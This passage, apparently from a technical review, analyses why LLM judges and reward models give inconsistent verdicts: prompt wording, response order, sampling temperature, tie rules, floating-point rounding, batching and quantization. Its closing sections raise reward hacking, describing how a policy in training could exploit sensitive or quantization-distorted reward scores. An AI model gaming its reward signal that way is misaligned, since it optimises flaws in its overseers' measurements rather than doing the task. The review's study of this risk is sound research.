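When an LLM judge's verdict changes after its instructions are reworded, the cause may be the new wording or random sampling. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this ambiguity with two judges that each choose response A half the time. One chooses at random under every wording, while the other always chooses A under half of the wordings and always B under the rest.

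Trying each wording once can't distinguish a judge that picks A or B at random from one whose verdict depends only on the wording, because both can give the same mixture of verdicts. Repeating a call with the same wording distinguishes them, because only the random judge's verdicts vary. Call variation is disagreement between identical calls, and prompt dependence is a systematic change in the probabilities of the verdicts from one wording to another. Repeated calls average out call variation, but not prompt dependence if the wording stays the same.

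### Splitting disagreement into four components

Judges may also favor the response they see first. Feng and colleagues therefore use K prompts that word the same instructions differently, show the two responses in both orders with each prompt, and call the judge R times for every combination. They record each verdict as A, B, tie or invalid output, where A and B refer to the same responses in either order.

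Let P_ko be the list of the four verdicts' probabilities for prompt k and order o. P_k is its average over the two orders, P_o is its average over the prompts, and P is the average over everything. If two calls each use a randomly chosen prompt and order, they disagree with probability 1 − ‖P‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This total is the sum of four averages:

- **Call:** 1 − ‖P_ko‖², the probability that two calls with the same prompt and order disagree.
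- **Prompt:** ‖P_k − P‖², the effect of the wording after averaging over both orders.
- **Order:** ‖P_o − P‖², the effect of the order after averaging over all wordings.
- **Interaction:** ‖P_ko − P_k − P_o + P‖², the extent to which the effect of the order differs between wordings.

Both judges in the example have a total of 0.5. The random judge's total comes entirely from the call component, while the total for the judge that depends on wording comes entirely from the prompt component. If a judge always chose the response shown first, the whole 0.5 would come from the order component.

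### Why too few calls exaggerate prompt dependence

Researchers have to estimate these probabilities from R calls. The obvious method, the plug-in estimate, uses the observed frequencies. With four calls per combination, however, the random judge might choose A three times under one prompt and once under another, and the plug-in estimate would count this accident as prompt dependence. If U is the call component, the average excess is

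(K − 1)U / (2KR).

The excess arises because squaring a frequency also compares each call with itself. Suppose four calls give A, A, A and B. The squared frequencies add up to 0.625, but only three of the six pairs of different calls agree, a rate of 0.5. Feng and colleagues' correction counts only pairs of different calls, so it needs at least two calls per combination. The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can fall slightly below zero when there is little or no prompt dependence.

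For Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, the plug-in estimate of the prompt component was 0.055 and the corrected estimate was 0.011. With K = 48, R = 4 and U = 0.354, the formula gives 47 × 0.354 / 384 = 0.043, which accounts for the difference. About four fifths of the apparent prompt dependence was therefore due to chance.

Feng and colleagues tested the correction on prompts with identical text but different labels, so the true prompt component was zero. With two calls per combination, the plug-in estimate was 0.041 and the corrected estimate was −0.005.

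The correction can also change which judge looks more stable. On 50 items with six prompts and four calls per item-prompt pair, the plug-in estimate of sensitivity to wording was higher for Qwen3.6 (0.025) than for Gemma 3 (0.019). After correction, the estimates were 0.005 for Qwen and 0.018 for Gemma. Qwen had looked more sensitive because its calls were noisier. The reversal is clear for these 50 items, but the 95% interval for the difference between the judges just includes zero when it allows for a different choice of items.

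### More prompt dependence at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to zero is the usual way to make a judge consistent. Feng and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B on 40 items, using 48 prompts, both orders and four calls per combination. The table shows the corrected components at temperatures 1 and 0.

| Component | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.354 → 0.006 | 0.045 → 0.000 |
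| Prompt | 0.011 → 0.054 | 0.019 → 0.033 |
| Order | 0.055 → 0.178 | 0.058 → 0.063 |
| Interaction | 0.010 → 0.052 | 0.017 → 0.031 |
| Total | 0.430 → 0.290 | 0.139 → 0.126 |

Qwen's prompt component rose 4.79-fold (interval 3.3 to 8.5, reflecting uncertainty from the limited number of calls). The plug-in estimate, however, was 0.055 at both temperatures, because the drop in chance variation offset the growth in prompt dependence. In further tests on 320 new items and with 24 new prompts, the prompt component again rose in both models.

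Agreement between single Qwen calls with different prompts rose from 57% to 71%, as total disagreement fell. However, repeating the same call cannot remove most of the disagreement that remained. Simpler measures would have missed this and made Qwen seem less sensitive to wording than before.

A model with two prompts shows how this can happen. Suppose one prompt gives response A log-odds of a and the other gives it log-odds of −a. At temperature T, the judge chooses A with probability σ(a/T) under one prompt and σ(−a/T) under the other, so

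prompt component = ½ tanh²(a / 2T), and call component = ½ / cosh²(a / 2T).

The prompt and call components always add up to 0.5. With a = 1 and T = 1, the judge chooses A 73% of the time under one prompt and 27% under the other, so the prompt component is 0.11 and the call component is 0.39. At T = 0.2, the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7%, and the components are 0.49 and 0.01. Lowering the temperature turns a slight preference into a near-certain choice without changing which response each prompt favors. If both prompts favor the same response, lowering the temperature instead leads the judge to choose that response under both, and the prompt component goes to zero.

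People have not yet checked that all the wordings mean the same thing, so part of the prompt component could reflect real changes in the instructions. This is less of a concern in one group of 12 prompts, which contain the same five sentences in different orders. Qwen's prompt component still rose from 0.007 to 0.046 in that group.

Other settings also move variation from one component to another. Adding worked examples to Qwen's instructions reduced the prompt component from 0.003 to almost zero but raised the order component from 0.098 to 0.167. Letting Gemma reason before its verdict raised the call component from 0.013 to 0.093 but also brought its verdicts closer to the correct answers on average.

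### Votes that end in ties

Feng and colleagues also collected separate groups of four votes, using two prompts in both orders. Their original rule picks the response with the most votes and abstains on a tie. At temperature 0, the share of Qwen's groups that split two to two rose from 19% to 39%.

A preference for the first position caused most of these ties. In 905 of 929 such ties, collected in five experiments at temperature 0, all four calls chose the response shown first. Each response got two votes because two of the four calls showed the responses in swapped order.

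Whether lowering the temperature looks better or worse therefore depends on how ties are handled. Qwen's accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when ties led to abstention and rose by 8.0 points when a coin flip decided them. Neither change is clearly different from zero on these 40 items, but the 9.84-point gap between them is. The gap equals half the increase in ties because a coin flip is right half the time.

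A judge's average accuracy alone does not predict the result of such a vote. If a judge chooses the correct response 60% of the time in either order, four votes, two in each order, give a correct majority 48% of the time, a wrong one 18% of the time, and a tie 35% of the time. A second judge that is right 100% of the time in one order and 20% in the other also averages 60%, but its four votes give a correct majority 36% of the time, never a wrong one, and a tie 64% of the time. The second judge's vote totals vary less, but they produce a correct decision less often. If a coin flip settles ties, however, the second judge is more accurate, at 68% compared with 65%.

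With the abstention rule, lowering the temperature reduced Qwen's wrong decisions by 12.8 points but increased abstentions. By Feng and colleagues' estimates, this is an improvement if an abstention is less than 87% as bad as a mistake. The data firmly support an improvement only if an abstention is less than about 17% as bad.

### Other studies and their controls for chance

Four other studies reword text or repeat calls, but they control for chance in different ways. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) calls each judge twice with each of two wordings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compares five wordings and measures repeatability in a separate, smaller test. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeats each comparison 50 times but randomizes the order of the responses. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026)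 presents software that edits the responses rather than the judge's instructions, and it reports repeated calls as a separate test.

| Study | Judges | Material | Separates call variation from prompt dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | 25 | 880 items, two wordings each | Yes, for each judge and task |
| Subasic and colleagues | 5 | 12 data sets, five wordings | Roughly, with one small baseline |
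| Yagubyan | 2 | 29 questions, 10 of them with two wordings | No |
| Dev and colleagues | 4 | 10 to 16 samples per benchmark | No, but it measures repeatability |

### Agreement lost to rewording

Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract how often a judge agrees with itself on an identical prompt from how often it agrees across two wordings. A negative result means that rewording costs more agreement than repetition does. If p and q are the lists of verdict probabilities under the two wordings, the expected difference is

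−½ ‖p − q‖².

For two wordings in a single order, Feng and colleagues' prompt component is ¼ ‖p − q‖², so the two studies measure the same thing on different scales.

The judges came from eight developers, and all but one ran at temperature 0. The average loss of agreement was 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It was 5.7 points for checking facts, 4.5 for choosing the response people preferred, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Judges from the same developer may share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues treated each developer's judges as one cluster. The loss was still greater than zero on all four tasks, but only the losses for coherence and fact-checking clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest loss the researchers consider important in practice.

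Much of the large loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. Merging the ratings into high and low reduced the loss to 7.4 points, and most disagreements were only one point apart. Larger models were not reliably more stable. Among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the loss did not shrink steadily with size on any task.

A judge can also show a small loss in agreement across wordings because its verdicts already vary between identical calls. On coherence, one DeepSeek V4 Flash configuration agreed with itself 63.0% of the time on repeated calls and 62.8% of the time across wordings, a loss of only 0.2 points. Llama 3 8B lost 33.2 points, but its repeated verdicts always matched. DeepSeek's small loss does not make it a stable judge, and Feng and colleagues' two-prompt model suggests that its prompt dependence might grow if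 its calls became less random. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from the 11 of 98 judge-task combinations in which the judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

The software used to run a judge can have the same effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself on 99.8% of coherence ratings when called directly, and rewording lowered that agreement by 20.6 points. When it ran through an agent program that sends items in batches of 50, it agreed with itself only 68.4% of the time, and rewording lowered that agreement by 12.4 points. The drop was smaller even though the judge was less consistent both on repeated runs and under rewording.

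Nobody independently checked that both instructions in each of the 40 pairs call for the same judgment, although the researchers publish all of them. The researchers also do not count refusals as changed verdicts. This matters because a rewording that makes a judge refuse leaves the user without a verdict, and Claude Sonnet declined about a quarter of the calls on the relevance task, which uses medical texts.

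### Five wordings, human annotators and model rankings

Subasic and colleagues ran each judge with its original prompt and four paraphrases, at a temperature close to zero. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 across five identical runs on 100 samples per model. Across the five wordings, the paper's headline figure is 0.24, but its table of results by judge type gives an average of 0.40.

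Ten human annotators rated 650 examples using the same sets of instructions, with a kappa of 0.80. A single model's agreement with itself across wordings was lower, even though the human figure also includes differences between people. In an earlier study that Subasic and colleagues cite, paraphrasing the guidelines lowered human agreement from 0.81 to 0.72.

Variation between identical calls is unlikely to explain such a large drop, given how well the identical runs agreed. The size of the effect in a particular task is less certain, because the baseline is small and repeatability can differ greatly between tasks, as Bellibatlu and colleagues found. At a temperature of 0.7, five identical runs had a kappa of only 0.39, about as low as the average across five wordings at a temperature near zero. Without a repeat baseline, researchers using that temperature could mistake ordinary variation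 between calls for prompt dependence.

Rewording the judge's prompt also changed which language model appeared best. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models on 100 samples per task. When the judge checked whether answers to reading questions were correct, 43% of the positions in the ranking changed between prompts. GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to fourth. On one set of dialogues, the ranking stayed the same under all five prompts.

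The paper doesn't report how much the rankings would change if the same prompt were run again. If two models are almost equally good, a few different verdicts are enough to swap their ranks. The reversals show that a ranking from one prompt and 100 samples can be fragile, but they don't show how much of that fragility comes from the prompt's wording.

### Results that could come from chance or order

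Yagubyan tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 1 on pairs of good responses. The flip rate, the share of calls that differ from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. It exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions for each judge. The two judges preferred the same response on only 76% of the questions.

The flip rate combines the judge's variation between calls with the effect of response order, because the order changed at random between calls. A judge that always chose the response shown first would have a flip rate of almost 50% without any randomness. The paper also uses "A" both for the response shown first and for the response that GPT-4o-mini wrote. GPT-4o-mini mostly chose A on 72% of the questions, which could therefore reflect a preference for the first position or for its own writing.

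At temperature 0, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, but one question still had a flip rate of 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's computations, since rounding and batching can change a verdict even without random sampling. If the answer order still varied in this test, a preference for one position could also explain the flips.

Grading responses separately gives cleaner evidence of variation between repeated calls, because the judge sees only one response at a time. When the two judges graded each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, 45% of the variance in the grades was between repeated calls rather than between questions. The standard deviation between calls was about 0.6 points, which is larger than the average gap of 0.2 to 0.4 points between the two responses to a question.

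Yagubyan also compared two wordings on 10 questions, with 20 calls per wording, and found that the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Repeating the same wording might have changed almost as many verdicts. If a judge chooses A 55% of the time, two batches of 20 calls with an identical prompt will have opposite majorities 29% of the time. The experiment therefore does not establish that the verdict depends on the wording.

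Dev and colleagues, at the research organization RAND, paraphrased and reformatted responses and recorded how often four judges gave the expected grade. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected grade to 60% of paraphrased essays but only 37.5% of essays resubmitted unchanged. On FORTRESS, a safety benchmark with yes-or-no verdicts, the figures were 57.5% for paraphrases and 83% for repeats. Comparing paraphrases with repeats suggests that paraphrasing made the judges less likely to give the expected grade on FORTRESS but not on the essays, although each figure comes from only about 10 samples per judge.

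The same comparison weakens the conclusion that formatting disturbs judges more than paraphrasing does. When essays had changed spacing or indentation, the judges gave the expected grade 35% to 53% of the time, which is lower than for paraphrases but about the same as for unchanged essays. On FORTRESS, formatting had less effect than paraphrasing. These scores also measure agreement with an expected grade, so a judge that gives the same wrong grade every time loses points even though it is stable.

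### What averaging repairs and what it costs

Showing the responses in both orders doubles the number of calls and cancels a constant preference for one position, but it often leaves a tie. It does not remove call variation or prompt dependence. For the average of four votes from two prompts in both orders, the variance is approximately

(prompt component) / 2 + (call component) / 4.

With Qwen's components, this gives 0.094 at temperature 1, of which 94% is call variation. At temperature 0 it gives 0.028, of which 95% is prompt dependence. More calls with the same two prompts would therefore help at temperature 1 but hardly help at temperature 0.

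Using four prompts, each in one order, instead of two reduces the variance only if the prompt component is larger than the interaction component. For Qwen at temperature 0, the two components are nearly equal, so the choice makes almost no difference.

Yagubyan estimates how many calls to a judge it takes to get a stable majority. A single call matched the majority of all 50 calls 86.6% of the time, and a majority of 11 calls matched it 95% of the time. On the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 calls to reach 90%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict under one prompt. That verdict may still be wrong or depend on the prompt's wording.

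Subasic and colleagues found that averaging scores over five prompts, instead of using only the default prompt, raised the correlation with human ratings on three data sets, from 0.42 to 0.54, 0.47 to 0.55 and 0.49 to 0.54. Accepting a score only when more than half of the prompts agreed on it gave correlations of up to 0.63, but this rule leaves out items with no majority score. When they used the average score for those items, the correlation was higher than with plain averaging on one data set and lower on the other two. They did not test five calls with a single prompt at a higher temperature, so some of the improvement may come from repetition rather than from varied wording.

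Using five prompts takes five times as many calls as using one. To reduce this, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict already matches the majority, and they report an average of 1.99 calls per item. Their calculation assumes that 69% of all items need only one call, but 69% is the share of stable items that the classifier recognizes. On tasks with more than two possible grades, only 44% of first verdicts match the majority. With the classifier's reported error rates, the average for those tasks would be about three calls.

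Feng and colleagues examined two more elaborate ways of combining verdicts. PGED builds a consistent ranking from several evaluations, and TrustJudge combines the probabilities of the verdicts in both orders. Both methods raised accuracy and removed contradictions between orders, but they left different kinds of error. Doubling the number of calls cut PGED's remaining disagreement between prompts from 18.3% to 11.0%, so most of it came from variation between calls. More calls barely helped TrustJudge, because most of its remaining disagreement came from the prompts' wording.

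Voting is not always worth the extra calls. Feng and colleagues used earlier measurements to choose between a single call and four votes for each combination of judge, temperature and tie rule. On 120 new items, across eight combinations, choosing this way was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than always voting, but only 0.9 points more accurate than always using a single call.

### Consistent judges that are wrong

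Averaging brings a verdict closer to the judge's own average, which may be far from the correct answer. Feng and colleagues separate these two errors. If V is the list of vote shares, P its average and e the correct verdict, then

average ‖V − e‖² = average ‖V − P‖² + ‖P − e‖².

More votes reduce only the variance, ‖V − P‖². For Gemma at temperature 0, variance accounted for only 0.020 of the four-vote average's total error of 0.379, so even unlimited votes from the same prompts would have removed only about 5% of the error.

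A judge can also be highly repeatable and still strongly prefer one position, since a judge that always chose the response shown first would be perfectly repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 on repeatability, where 1 is perfect, but the share of wins for one position differed from 50% by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 12.5 for Gemini.

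Swapping the order of the two responses reveals a judge's preference for one position, but if the judge makes the same mistake in both orders and under every rewording, only a comparison with correct answers reveals it. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same verdict every time a preference item was repeated. Norman and colleagues found that the same model chose the better response only 66% of the time on JudgeBench, a benchmark with correct answers, where guessing would be right about half the time.

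## Score changes caused by rounding, batching and quantization

A reward model can give the same text two different scores because computers round the result of almost every calculation, and the rounding errors depend on the number format, the hardware and the other texts in the batch. Quantization, which stores or computes numbers with fewer bits, adds larger errors.

### Why the order of addition matters

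Language models mostly use three number formats: FP32, which takes 32 bits per number, and FP16 and BF16 (bfloat16), which take 16. Their precision depends on how many bits store the number's fraction. FP32 uses 23, FP16 uses 10 and BF16 uses 7, because BF16 uses more bits than FP16 to cover a wider range of sizes. Between 8 and 16, neighboring BF16 numbers are 8 / 2⁷ = 0.0625 apart, so scores of 12.31 and 12.30 both round to 12.3125 and the margin of 0.01 disappears.

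Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so adding less than half of that to 1 has no effect. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time therefore gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to raise the total to 1.0078. In FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers, though order can still matter in other sums.

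### How batching and padding change the calculation

A GPU splits long sums into parts, adds up the parts in parallel and combines the results. Its software chooses the split based on the shape of the matrices, which depends on the number and length of the texts in the batch. A response can therefore get one score on its own and another in a batch of 32.

These differences are deterministic. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) found that repeating a calculation with the same batch and settings reproduced the output exactly on every system they tested. The differences look random to users of an online service because the number of requests keeps changing, which changes the batch. Thinking Machines Lab, in a 2025 analysis that Willison quotes, considers this the main reason identical requests get different outputs.

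All texts in a batch must have the same length, so software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, which the model is meant to ignore. Padding changes the shape of the matrices and can also change the input. If the padding is on the left, a 200-token response in a batch of width 500 occupies positions 300 to 499 instead of 0 to 199. Models such as GPT-2 add a different learned vector at each position, so this shift changes the vectors added to the response's tokens.

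Kasa and colleagues trained 180 small text classifiers and measured both effects. Different padding changed the predicted label in about one in five comparisons for the GPT-2-based classifiers, and in none for those padded on the right. Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect. More precise arithmetic would not have removed it, because the padding changed the classifier's input. A left-padded Qwen3 model, whose position encoding depends on the distances between tokens, also kept all its labels.

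Changing only the batch shape changed no labels in FP32. In BF16, it shifted predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points, but labels changed mainly where two classes were nearly tied.

### How large the rounding errors are

Reward model scores computed in FP32 change very little with batch size or inference software. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy, 2026) compared scores from batches of one and eight. The scores were identical on a CPU and differed by at most 0.0016 on a GPU. Switching inference software changed GPU scores by up to 0.0042. A margin of 0.01 between two scores would keep its sign even if both moved by that much in opposite directions. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found an even smaller batch effect, averaging 0.0000002, for COMET, a model that scores translations from 0 to 1.

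The 16-bit formats are much less precise. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how batching affects Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general language model. They ran 32,640 next-token predictions both alone and in batches of 32, and recorded how much the gap between the two highest token scores changed.

| Format | Smallest step | Standard deviation of the change | Changed predictions |
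|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0 |
| FP16 | 0.0078 | 0.011 | 45 |
| BF16 | 0.0625 | 0.084 | 320 |

The errors in BF16 were eight times as large as in FP16, as expected from BF16 having three fewer fraction bits. The errors also depended on the length of the text. Batching had no effect on sequences of 512 tokens, so a test at a single length can wrongly suggest that a model is unaffected by batching.

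Scores can move by several steps at once. In *Factorized Context Attention*, Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues (2026) ran a general 4-billion-parameter language model in BF16 to answer multiple-choice questions about novels. Running eight sequences at a time instead of one moved the answer scores by a median of 0.25 and by up to 1.75, but changed only five or six of 225 answers, depending on how they combined the scores.

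*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that rounding errors in a model's internal vectors have no consistent direction. Increasing the batch size from 4 to 16 changed the vectors about as much as increasing it from 4 to 8, as if the rounding errors at each batch size were unrelated.

### When one changed token changes the whole answer

Rounding matters more when a model generates text, because each token depends on the earlier ones. Yuan and colleagues ran four general language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The models always chose the most likely next token, so exact arithmetic would have produced the same answer every time.

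With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, more than 90% of the answers to 500 mathematics problems differed between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. At one point where two answers diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9% in one run. In the other run, "know" was less likely than "have" by 0.01 percentage points.

Across the configurations, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder problems, had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points in BF16, 5.7 in FP16 and zero in FP32. On the set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was only about one point, even though most answers had changed.

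FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with FP32 throughout.

A reward model computes its score in a single pass, so its rounding errors cannot grow in this way, but a judge that writes an explanation before its verdict can have the same problem as the models in this experiment.

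### Why 8-bit outputs depend on the rest of the batch

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, production systems use 8-bit reward models to score responses during reinforcement learning. Some 8-bit methods round both the weights and the activations, which are the numbers that pass between layers. Rounding activations can magnify tiny errors in them. If the available values are 0.1 apart, activations of 0.0499 and 0.0501 become 0 and 0.1, and the difference between them grows 500-fold.

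*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit quantization method, on general language models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. With LLM.int8(), rearranging the batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the models' choices between two answers, compared with at most 0.6% in FP16. Padding alone changed 2.2% to 5.6% of choices, compared with at most 0.4% in FP16. In two of the six models, rearranging the batches changed more choices than switching from FP16 to 8 bits did.

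The dependence on the batch remained in five of the six models when Abbas and colleagues turned off another possible cause, the step in which LLM.int8() picks out unusually large activations across the whole batch and keeps them in 16 bits. The dependence disappeared when they kept all the activations in 16 bits. NF4, a 4-bit method that rounds only the weights, was nearly unaffected by batching and padding.

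None of these studies measured how 8-bit quantization changes a reward model's scores. The closest evidence is from COMET, a translation metric trained on human ratings. Zouhar and colleagues found that its FP16 scores matched FP32 to three digits. An 8-bit version raised the average score for English-to-German translations from 0.822 to 0.852, but how often it agreed with people on which of two translation systems was better fell from 88.5% to 38.5%.

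### Changed preferences behind a stable accuracy

The most detailed evidence on reward models comes from Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*. They compared BF16 models with versions whose weights have only 4 bits. Such a weight can take just 16 values, which the software multiplies by a scale shared by a block of weights. They tested four quantizers:

- **INT4-RTN** rounds each weight to the nearest of several evenly spaced values.
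- **NF4 and FP4** use two different sets of unevenly spaced values.
- **GPTQ** uses example texts to choose rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original.

The researchers applied all four quantization methods to six Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and every method except GPTQ to two GRM reward models. On 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, quantization changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of the preferences. The table shows four of the 30 combinations of model and method.

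| Reward model | Quantizer | Accuracy | Changed preferences | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | INT4-RTN | 87.5% → 82.6% | 12.3% | 258 | 110 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | NF4 | 88.41% → 88.38% | 4.0% | 60 | 59 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | INT4-RTN | 93.2% → 92.9% | 3.0% | 50 | 40 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | NF4 | 95.1% → 94.9% | 1.2% | 21 | 15 |

With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 119 preferences changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.03 percentage points because 60 of the changes were new errors and 59 were corrections. The same happened with one of three LLM judges, Qwen2.5-7B, where INT4-RTN changed 6.4% of preferences but raised accuracy by only 0.07 points.

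The errors do not always cancel out. With the smallest model and INT4-RTN, 82% of the close preferences were right before quantization. The wrong ones were about twice as likely to change as the right ones (31% against 16%), but there were so many more right ones that far more preferences changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

### Estimating the chance of a reversal

Shewale and colleagues treat quantization as adding a random error to the margin. If the original margin is m and the error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the preference reverses when the error has the opposite sign to m and is larger than |m|. The probability is

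P(reversal) = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To find σ, they subtract the original margin from the quantized one for many pairs and take the standard deviation of the differences.

For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model quantized to NF4, σ is 0.87 on RewardBench. A margin of 0.5 is 0.57 standard deviations from zero, so the preference reverses with probability Φ(−0.57), or 28%. With a margin of 2, the probability falls to 1.1%.

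In these terms, a near-tie is an ill-conditioned decision, because a slight change in the margin can move it across zero and reverse the choice between two responses. Shewale and colleagues call the range where |m| is less than 2σ the vulnerability window. At least 89% of the reversals occurred there in every combination of reward model and quantizer.

The formula is less accurate at predicting how many preferences change, and it overestimated the total for all 30 combinations. For the Llama model with NF4, it predicted that 7.3% of preferences would change on pairs not used to estimate σ, but 3.8% did. This may be because some quantizers shrink all the margins, which raises σ without reversing any preferences. However, allowing for this improved the predictions for only 17 of the 30 combinations, and Shewale and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

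For LLM judges, the formula can underestimate how many preferences will change, which is the more dangerous error. A judge's margin here is the difference between its scores for the verdict tokens A and B, averaged over both orders of the responses. With INT4-RTN, the formula predicted that 23.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's preferences would change, but 37.6% did. Many of the preferences that changed had margins of 3σ to 5σ, where a normal distribution allows almost no reversals.

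Counting reversed preferences directly is often better than using the formula. On RewardBench, the share of reversed preferences among 200 pairs predicted the share among the remaining pairs with an average error of 1.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the formula. The formula did better when estimates from one data set were applied to another, because it accounts for their different margins.

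### Why small reward models change more

Among the Qwen3 models, NF4 quantization changed 6.8% of preferences at 0.6 billion parameters and 1.2% at 8 billion. The ratio of σ to the standard deviation of the margins fell from 0.34 to 0.10. On a larger set of comparisons that included mathematics problems, the share of margins inside the vulnerability window fell from 24.9% to 7.0%. The larger model is more stable because fewer of its preferences are near-ties relative to its quantization error.

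A more accurate quantizer can change more preferences. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, GPTQ's errors in the layers' outputs were about a third as large as INT4-RTN's, but GPTQ changed 9.2% of preferences, compared with 7.0% for INT4-RTN. GPTQ minimizes the size of these errors without weighting them by how strongly they affect the margin.

### Choosing among 64 answers

Near-ties are more common in best-of-N selection than in a benchmark of good and bad responses, because the highest of many scores are often close together. Rounding to BF16 also creates exact ties. One reward model produced only 32 to 39 different scores per problem for 64 answers, and the highest score was tied on 12% to 15% of problems.

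Shewale and colleagues used original and quantized reward models to select from the same 64 responses to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Across six combinations of model and quantizer, the selected response changed in 14.6% to 65.7% of cases where both versions had a single highest-scoring response, and in 21.1% to 82.1% of cases when ties were included. The final answer to the problem changed only 2.6% to 9.6% of the time.

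The Llama model quantized to NF4 picked a different response from the original model on 50.3% of problems, although its benchmark accuracy had barely changed. In 90.7% of these cases, both responses reached the same final answer. The original model's selections were correct 0.8 percentage points more often, but the uncertainty interval for this difference includes zero.

Most of these changes are harmless to a developer who needs only the solution to a mathematics problem. They matter to someone who wants to reproduce an experiment or an audit, or who trains another model on the selected responses, because half of those responses may be different. Outside mathematics, it is harder to tell whether a changed selection is harmless, because two pieces of advice with similar scores may differ in ways that nobody checks.

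GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify even a single rounding step. If four responses have the same BF16 score and a different batch raises one of them by 0.0625, that response's advantage rises from 0 to 1.73. Errors from batching may largely average out, but quantized weights stay the same throughout training, so a policy could learn to exploit the errors they cause.

One test gives some idea of this risk, though it involved no training. It used 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three persuasive wrong ones. INT4-RTN made the smallest Skywork model rank a wrong solution first on 10.5% of problems, up from 5.9%. But NF4 made the two GRM models do so less often. When Shewale and colleagues used more persuasive wrong solutions, quantization no longer had a clear effect, because these solutions often scored higher than the correct one even in BF16.

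Developers can reduce the loss of accuracy by scoring all the answers with the quantized model and rescoring the closest ones at higher precision. With 32 answers per problem and the smallest model, rescoring about a quarter of the comparisons in BF16 recovered 80% of the accuracy lost to INT4-RTN. When the researchers used the 8-billion-parameter model for rescoring, choosing the highest-scoring answers worked slightly better than choosing answers by margin.

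### Training for larger margins

Another approach is to train a model to have fewer near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this for the next-token choices of Qwen2.5-0.5B by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

max(0, M − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)).

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two highest token scores, and M is the desired gap between them. The penalty is zero if the gap is at least M. M is set to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured batch errors, so that the two tokens would stay in order even if the highest score fell by that percentile value and the second-highest rose by the same amount.

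On elementary school mathematics, 53.8% of answers differed between a batch of one and a batch of 32 after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 38.1% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The number of changed token choices fell from 197 to 128. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%, and smaller values of M reduced it by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. The training did not reduce the rounding errors, and the remaining changes occurred at the same median gap as before, 0.125. The penalty did not help on programming tasks, which were not in the training data.

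Applying the same idea to a reward model would lower specificity, because a penalty on every small margin would also push apart the scores of equally good answers.

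## Training experiments that link sensitivity to reward hacking

High sensitivity could cause reward hacking, because a policy can learn to make a harmless edit that sharply raises its score. The two could also occur together without one causing the other. As a policy moves towards unfamiliar kinds of text, the reward model may become both more sensitive and less accurate, and reducing its sensitivity would then not make it more accurate. Measuring sensitivity and reward hacking in the same training run cannot distinguish these explanations. Changing the training so that the policy avoids outputs with sensitive scores is a better test, provided the change has no other effects.

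### From flat maxima to sharp pairs

Ackermann and colleagues subtract a penalty from the training objective, a method called gradient regularization:

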